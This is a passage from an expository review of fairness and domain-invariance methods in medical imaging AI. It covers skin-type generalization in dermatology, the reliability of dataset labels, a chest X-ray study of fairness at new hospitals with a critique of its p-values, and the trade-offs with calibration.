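On the darkest skin, five of the six invariance methods beat ERM by 0.3 to 0.8 points. On the other two groups, all six match ERM or do worse. Standard deviations between runs are mostly 0.1 to 0.5 points, so CDANN's 0.8-point lead is probably more than random variation, but it is also the largest lead in eighteen comparisons, so chance may explain part of it. On average, DANN and CDANN tie with ERM, and IRM is two points worse. None of the methods comes close to failing completely on the unseen group.

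The last two rows show the method that Di Salvo and colleagues propose. Hyperbolic ERM is ordinary training in a curved space, where distances grow quickly towards the edge, so broad categories can sit near the centre with many finer ones spread around them. HypCBC adds a second branch whose features are compressed to two numbers, the size that revealed least about the domain in the probes described above. It then pulls the main branch's predictions towards those of the second. HypCBC beats ERM by 3.6 points, of which 2.6 come from the curved space and only 1.0 from the step meant to produce invariance. HypCBC's advantage over ERM held across a range of settings.

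These few results are the most direct evidence on step 5. All the skin-type tests above use the same collection of photographs, and most of the standard penalties were tested in only one experiment, with fixed features and untuned weights.

### How far to trust the skin labels

The photographs and their labels limit what any of these tests can show. Two dermatologists checked 504 of the images and found 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the labelled condition and 3.4% wrongly labelled. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) points out that the images come from two online atlases rather than from clinic visits with confirmed diagnoses. Di Salvo and colleagues cite an estimate that about 22% of the labels are noisy.

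The skin type labels are also uncertain. Groh and colleagues compared their annotators with a dermatologist on 312 images. Exact agreement ranged from 25% to 59% depending on the type, and agreement within one step from 71% to 85%. The training data therefore probably includes some people labelled type 4 whom a dermatologist would call type 5. If so, a model tested on type 5 as an "unseen" type has already trained on some examples of it, which may make transfer look easier than it is. Also, 25 of the 114 conditions have no type 6 images, so tests on type 6 cover fewer diseases.

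Skin type also varies with the source of the photograph. Du and colleagues found that when all skin types were present in training, ERM was 91.8% accurate on images from one atlas and 83.1% on images from the other. The most common skin type is type 4 in the first atlas and type 2 in the second, so part of any difference in accuracy between skin types may come from differences between the atlases.

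Averages over all conditions can hide opposite trends. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) reports accuracy by disease after training on skin types 1 and 2. For neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory diseases, accuracy fell as expected, from 31.1% on types 3–4 to 24.3% on types 5–6, but for psoriasis it rose from 49.5% to 75.3%.

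Newer work has not settled the question, partly because its test sets are small. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) adds synthetic images of different skin tones to the training data. One of its datasets has only 41 test images of dark skin in each round of testing, so misclassifying one more image lowers accuracy on that group by 2.4 percentage points.

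### Chest X-rays: known groups at new hospitals

Much more evidence exists on a neighbouring question, which is whether a model that treats groups equally at one hospital still does so at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. The number is the product of:

- four tasks: recognising a healthy X-ray ("No Finding"), fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly)
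- four attributes: age, race, sex, and sex combined with race
- six algorithms: ERM, resampling to balance the groups, group DRO, DANN, CDANN, and averaging the network's weights over the course of training
- twelve random settings, each with three random seeds

They measured unfairness by the error most likely to leave an ill person untreated. For the three diseases, this is the share of ill patients whom the model misses, and for "No Finding" it is the share whom the model classifies as healthy. The fairness gap is the difference in that error between two groups, such as Black and White patients, or patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. With ERM, the gap between those age groups was as large as 30 percentage points.

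The researchers then probed each network's features for the patient's age, race and sex, and found all three in the networks trained with ERM. Networks that encoded more of this information also tended to have larger fairness gaps, with correlations from 0.59 (collapsed lung, sex) to 0.82 (no finding, age). Yang and colleagues note that a network can encode race without using it, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the encoding caused the gap.

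In Boston, the remedies worked. On the enlarged-heart task, ERM missed ill patients in one of the two age groups 20 points more often than in the other, and group DRO and DANN could close that gap at a similar AUROC. These gains did not reliably carry over to X-rays from Stanford, two collections from Bethesda in Maryland, Alicante in Spain, and Hanoi. A model's overall accuracy in Boston predicted its accuracy elsewhere, but its fairness often didn't. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the gap at home with the gap elsewhere:

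| Correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

The correlation between models' fairness in Boston and their fairness at the other sites was 0.98 for effusion across age groups and −0.50 for collapsed lung across groups defined by sex and race. For collapsed lung, the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites.

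The models were trained on images from every group that these gaps compare, but not on images from the outside hospitals. The study therefore doesn't test step 5. Patients under 18 were absent from the Boston data, and they make up 21.8% of the images from Hanoi and 4.8% of one of the Bethesda collections. But the fairness gaps compare two groups of adults, so they don't show how the models did on children.

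Yang and colleagues next asked how to choose a model in Boston so that its gap would be smallest elsewhere. They first discarded models whose AUROC was well below that of the best ERM model, since a model can have a small gap by performing badly for every group. They then compared eight rules for choosing one of the rest, measuring how much larger the chosen model's gap was than the smallest one available at the new site. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. When they instead chose one model per algorithm, DANN had the smallest average gap.

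This is the best evidence in medicine that invariance to demographic groups helps in a new place. It covers 42 settings, but only 8 involve race, all at one outside hospital, Stanford. Only Boston and Stanford record race, so to reach the total of 42, Stanford must contribute 16 settings (four tasks for each of four attributes). Three other collections must contribute 8 each (four tasks, with age and sex), and the last must contribute 2, because it covers only collapsed lungs.

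### What the extreme p-values measure

Yang and colleagues report a p-value of 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ERM, and 9.60 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for choosing the model that reveals least against choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Both use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks two lists of numbers together and checks whether one list tends to come lower. With 42 numbers in each list, the smallest possible p-value is about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, which occurs when every number for DANN is below every number for ERM. The published values are far smaller, so the lists must have been longer.

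The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes resampling the data 1,000 times with replacement and recalculating the average gap each time. The p-values are consistent with a comparison of the 1,000 recalculated averages for DANN with the 1,000 for ERM. If the researchers calculated them this way, the p-values depend on the number of resamples, and resampling the same data 10,000 times would have made them even smaller.

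With 1,000 averages on each side, a p-value of 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ implies that a randomly chosen average for DANN is lower than a randomly chosen one for ERM about 80% of the time. This is a difference of about 0.8 standard errors, which most researchers would not call significant. For the two selection rules, the probability is about 76%. These estimates may be too harsh on DANN, because both methods were tested on the same 42 settings and a paired test could be more favourable. DANN's advantage is plausible, but the p-values greatly overstate how certain it is.

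MEDFAIR, a 2022 benchmark by Zong, Yang and Hospedales that compares eleven algorithms on nine medical imaging datasets, provides contrary evidence. The methods designed to reduce bias did not significantly improve fairness over ERM, either on data like the training data or on data from elsewhere. How the researchers chose among trained models affected fairness more than the choice of algorithm did. The two studies are easier to reconcile if we set aside the tiny p-values, since a modest advantage for DANN in one family of datasets could easily disappear among many others.

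### Where a gap at a new hospital comes from

Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into three parts. Write L(g, D) for the model's error on group g in dataset D. Then

$$L(g_1,\text{new})-L(g_2,\text{new})=\underbrace{L(g_1,\text{old})-L(g_2,\text{old})}_{\text{gap at home}}+\underbrace{L(g_1,\text{new})-L(g_1,\text{old})}_{\text{change for group 1}}-\underbrace{L(g_2,\text{new})-L(g_2,\text{old})}_{\text{change for group 2}}.$$

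A model can be fair at the hospital where it was trained and unfair at another if the move harms one group more than the other. In the study's example, an ERM model learned to recognise healthy X-rays at Stanford and was then applied to X-rays from Boston. At Stanford, it wrongly declared ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of −0.1 points. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points after rounding.

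The gap at the original hospital is the only part that a developer can measure and reduce in advance. The other two parts depend on how the new hospital differs, and Yang and colleagues found that these parts contributed substantially in every setting they examined. Penalties such as DANN's could make the two groups' changes in performance more alike if the move hurts one group more because the model relies on age or race. They can't help if, for instance, patients from one group have more advanced disease at the new hospital.

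### The cost in calibration

Even in Boston, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration on the "No Finding" task. A model is calibrated if its stated risks are right on average, so that 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk are ill. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. Fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores, which measure how well a model finds positive cases without too many false alarms.

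The conflict arises because prevalence differs between the groups. The visible sign from the earlier sections indicates a 47% risk in one group and a 77% risk in the other. A model that relies on this sign makes each kind of error equally often in both groups, so its fairness gap is zero. But if it assigns the same risk to everyone with the sign, such as the pooled average of 67% for groups of equal size, it overstates the risk by 20 percentage points in the first group and understates it by 10 in the second.

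When a model's stated risk is too high for one group and too low for another, doctors who act on it will treat some people in the first group unnecessarily and miss some in the second who need treatment. No training method can give both equal error rates and accurate risks while prevalence differs between the groups and the model's predictions are imperfect, so a developer has to decide which matters more for the intended use.

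### Whether to hide demographic information at all

Yang and colleagues themselves warn against removing all reliance on demographic information, and give sex and breast cancer as an example. Suppose a shadow on a scan is ten times as common in people with a disease as in people without it. If 5% of the women scanned and 0.1% of the men have the disease, the shadow means a risk of about 34% for a woman and 1% for a man. A model whose representation contains no information about sex has to assign both the same risk, about 21% if it was trained on equal numbers of women and men. Invariance therefore makes the prediction worse for both sexes, and the error bound for groups with unequal prevalence also applies.

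In skin images, the colour of a lesion helps identify both the disease and the person's skin tone. *FairDITA* describes this overlap as a basic limit on methods that suppress skin tone. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating*, argue that removing the link between group and diagnosis often discards useful clinical signs, and propose group-specific experts instead.

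The argument for hiding the information is strongest where the link between group and disease is unstable. Race may affect disease indirectly, for example through poverty, and Yang and colleagues point out that such effects can vary between places and over time. Label frequencies also differ between datasets, with 39.8% of the Boston X-rays labelled "No Finding", compared with 10.0% of those from Stanford. A model that learns how much more common a disease is among older or Black patients in Boston will apply the same adjustment in Hanoi, where it may be wrong. The link may also reflect unequal diagnosis, in which case a model that uses it repeats the inequality.

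Like domain-informed ERM, a model that takes group membership as an input has no guidance for a group missing from training. Du and colleagues tested this with an attribute-aware network, which receives the skin type along with the image. With all skin types in training, it scored 85.3%, slightly above ERM's 85.1%. On unseen types, it scored below ERM on all three splits, by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 points. Separate experts for each group have the same problem, because no expert exists for the new one. The objection to invariance is therefore weaker for unseen groups, but only because the alternative of using group membership isn't available.

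### Newer tests

Fairness has also failed to carry over between dermatology datasets. *MIFR* (2026) compares methods by the ratio of the lowest accuracy across skin types to the highest, so 1 means equal accuracy. On the paper's own test data, the MIFR method reached 0.87, ahead of PatchAlign (0.83) and FairDisCo (0.67), and the three had nearly the same overall accuracy. On an outside dataset, MIFR's ratio fell to 0.54 while PatchAlign's was 0.89, although MIFR was more accurate overall. The paper suggests that differences in the outside data affected under-represented skin tones unevenly, the kind of change that the decomposition of the chest X-ray gaps describes.

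Larger pretrained models have not removed the problem in chest X-rays. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* uses five international datasets to test a model trained on images and text. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and most often in some combinations of these groups, such as Black women. These gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists on the same tasks, and the model's features contained far more information about race than radiologists could extract.

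Varying the training images may be a simpler way to reduce that information. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of each image, made race and other demographic attributes harder to detect and improved fairness. This agrees with the link Yang and colleagues found between encoding demographic attributes and fairness gaps, and augmentation needs no penalty or group labels.

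Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers on the chest X-ray study, says in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients, since a developer's guarantee of fairness may not hold there. Zhang also says hospitals should train their own models when they have enough data.
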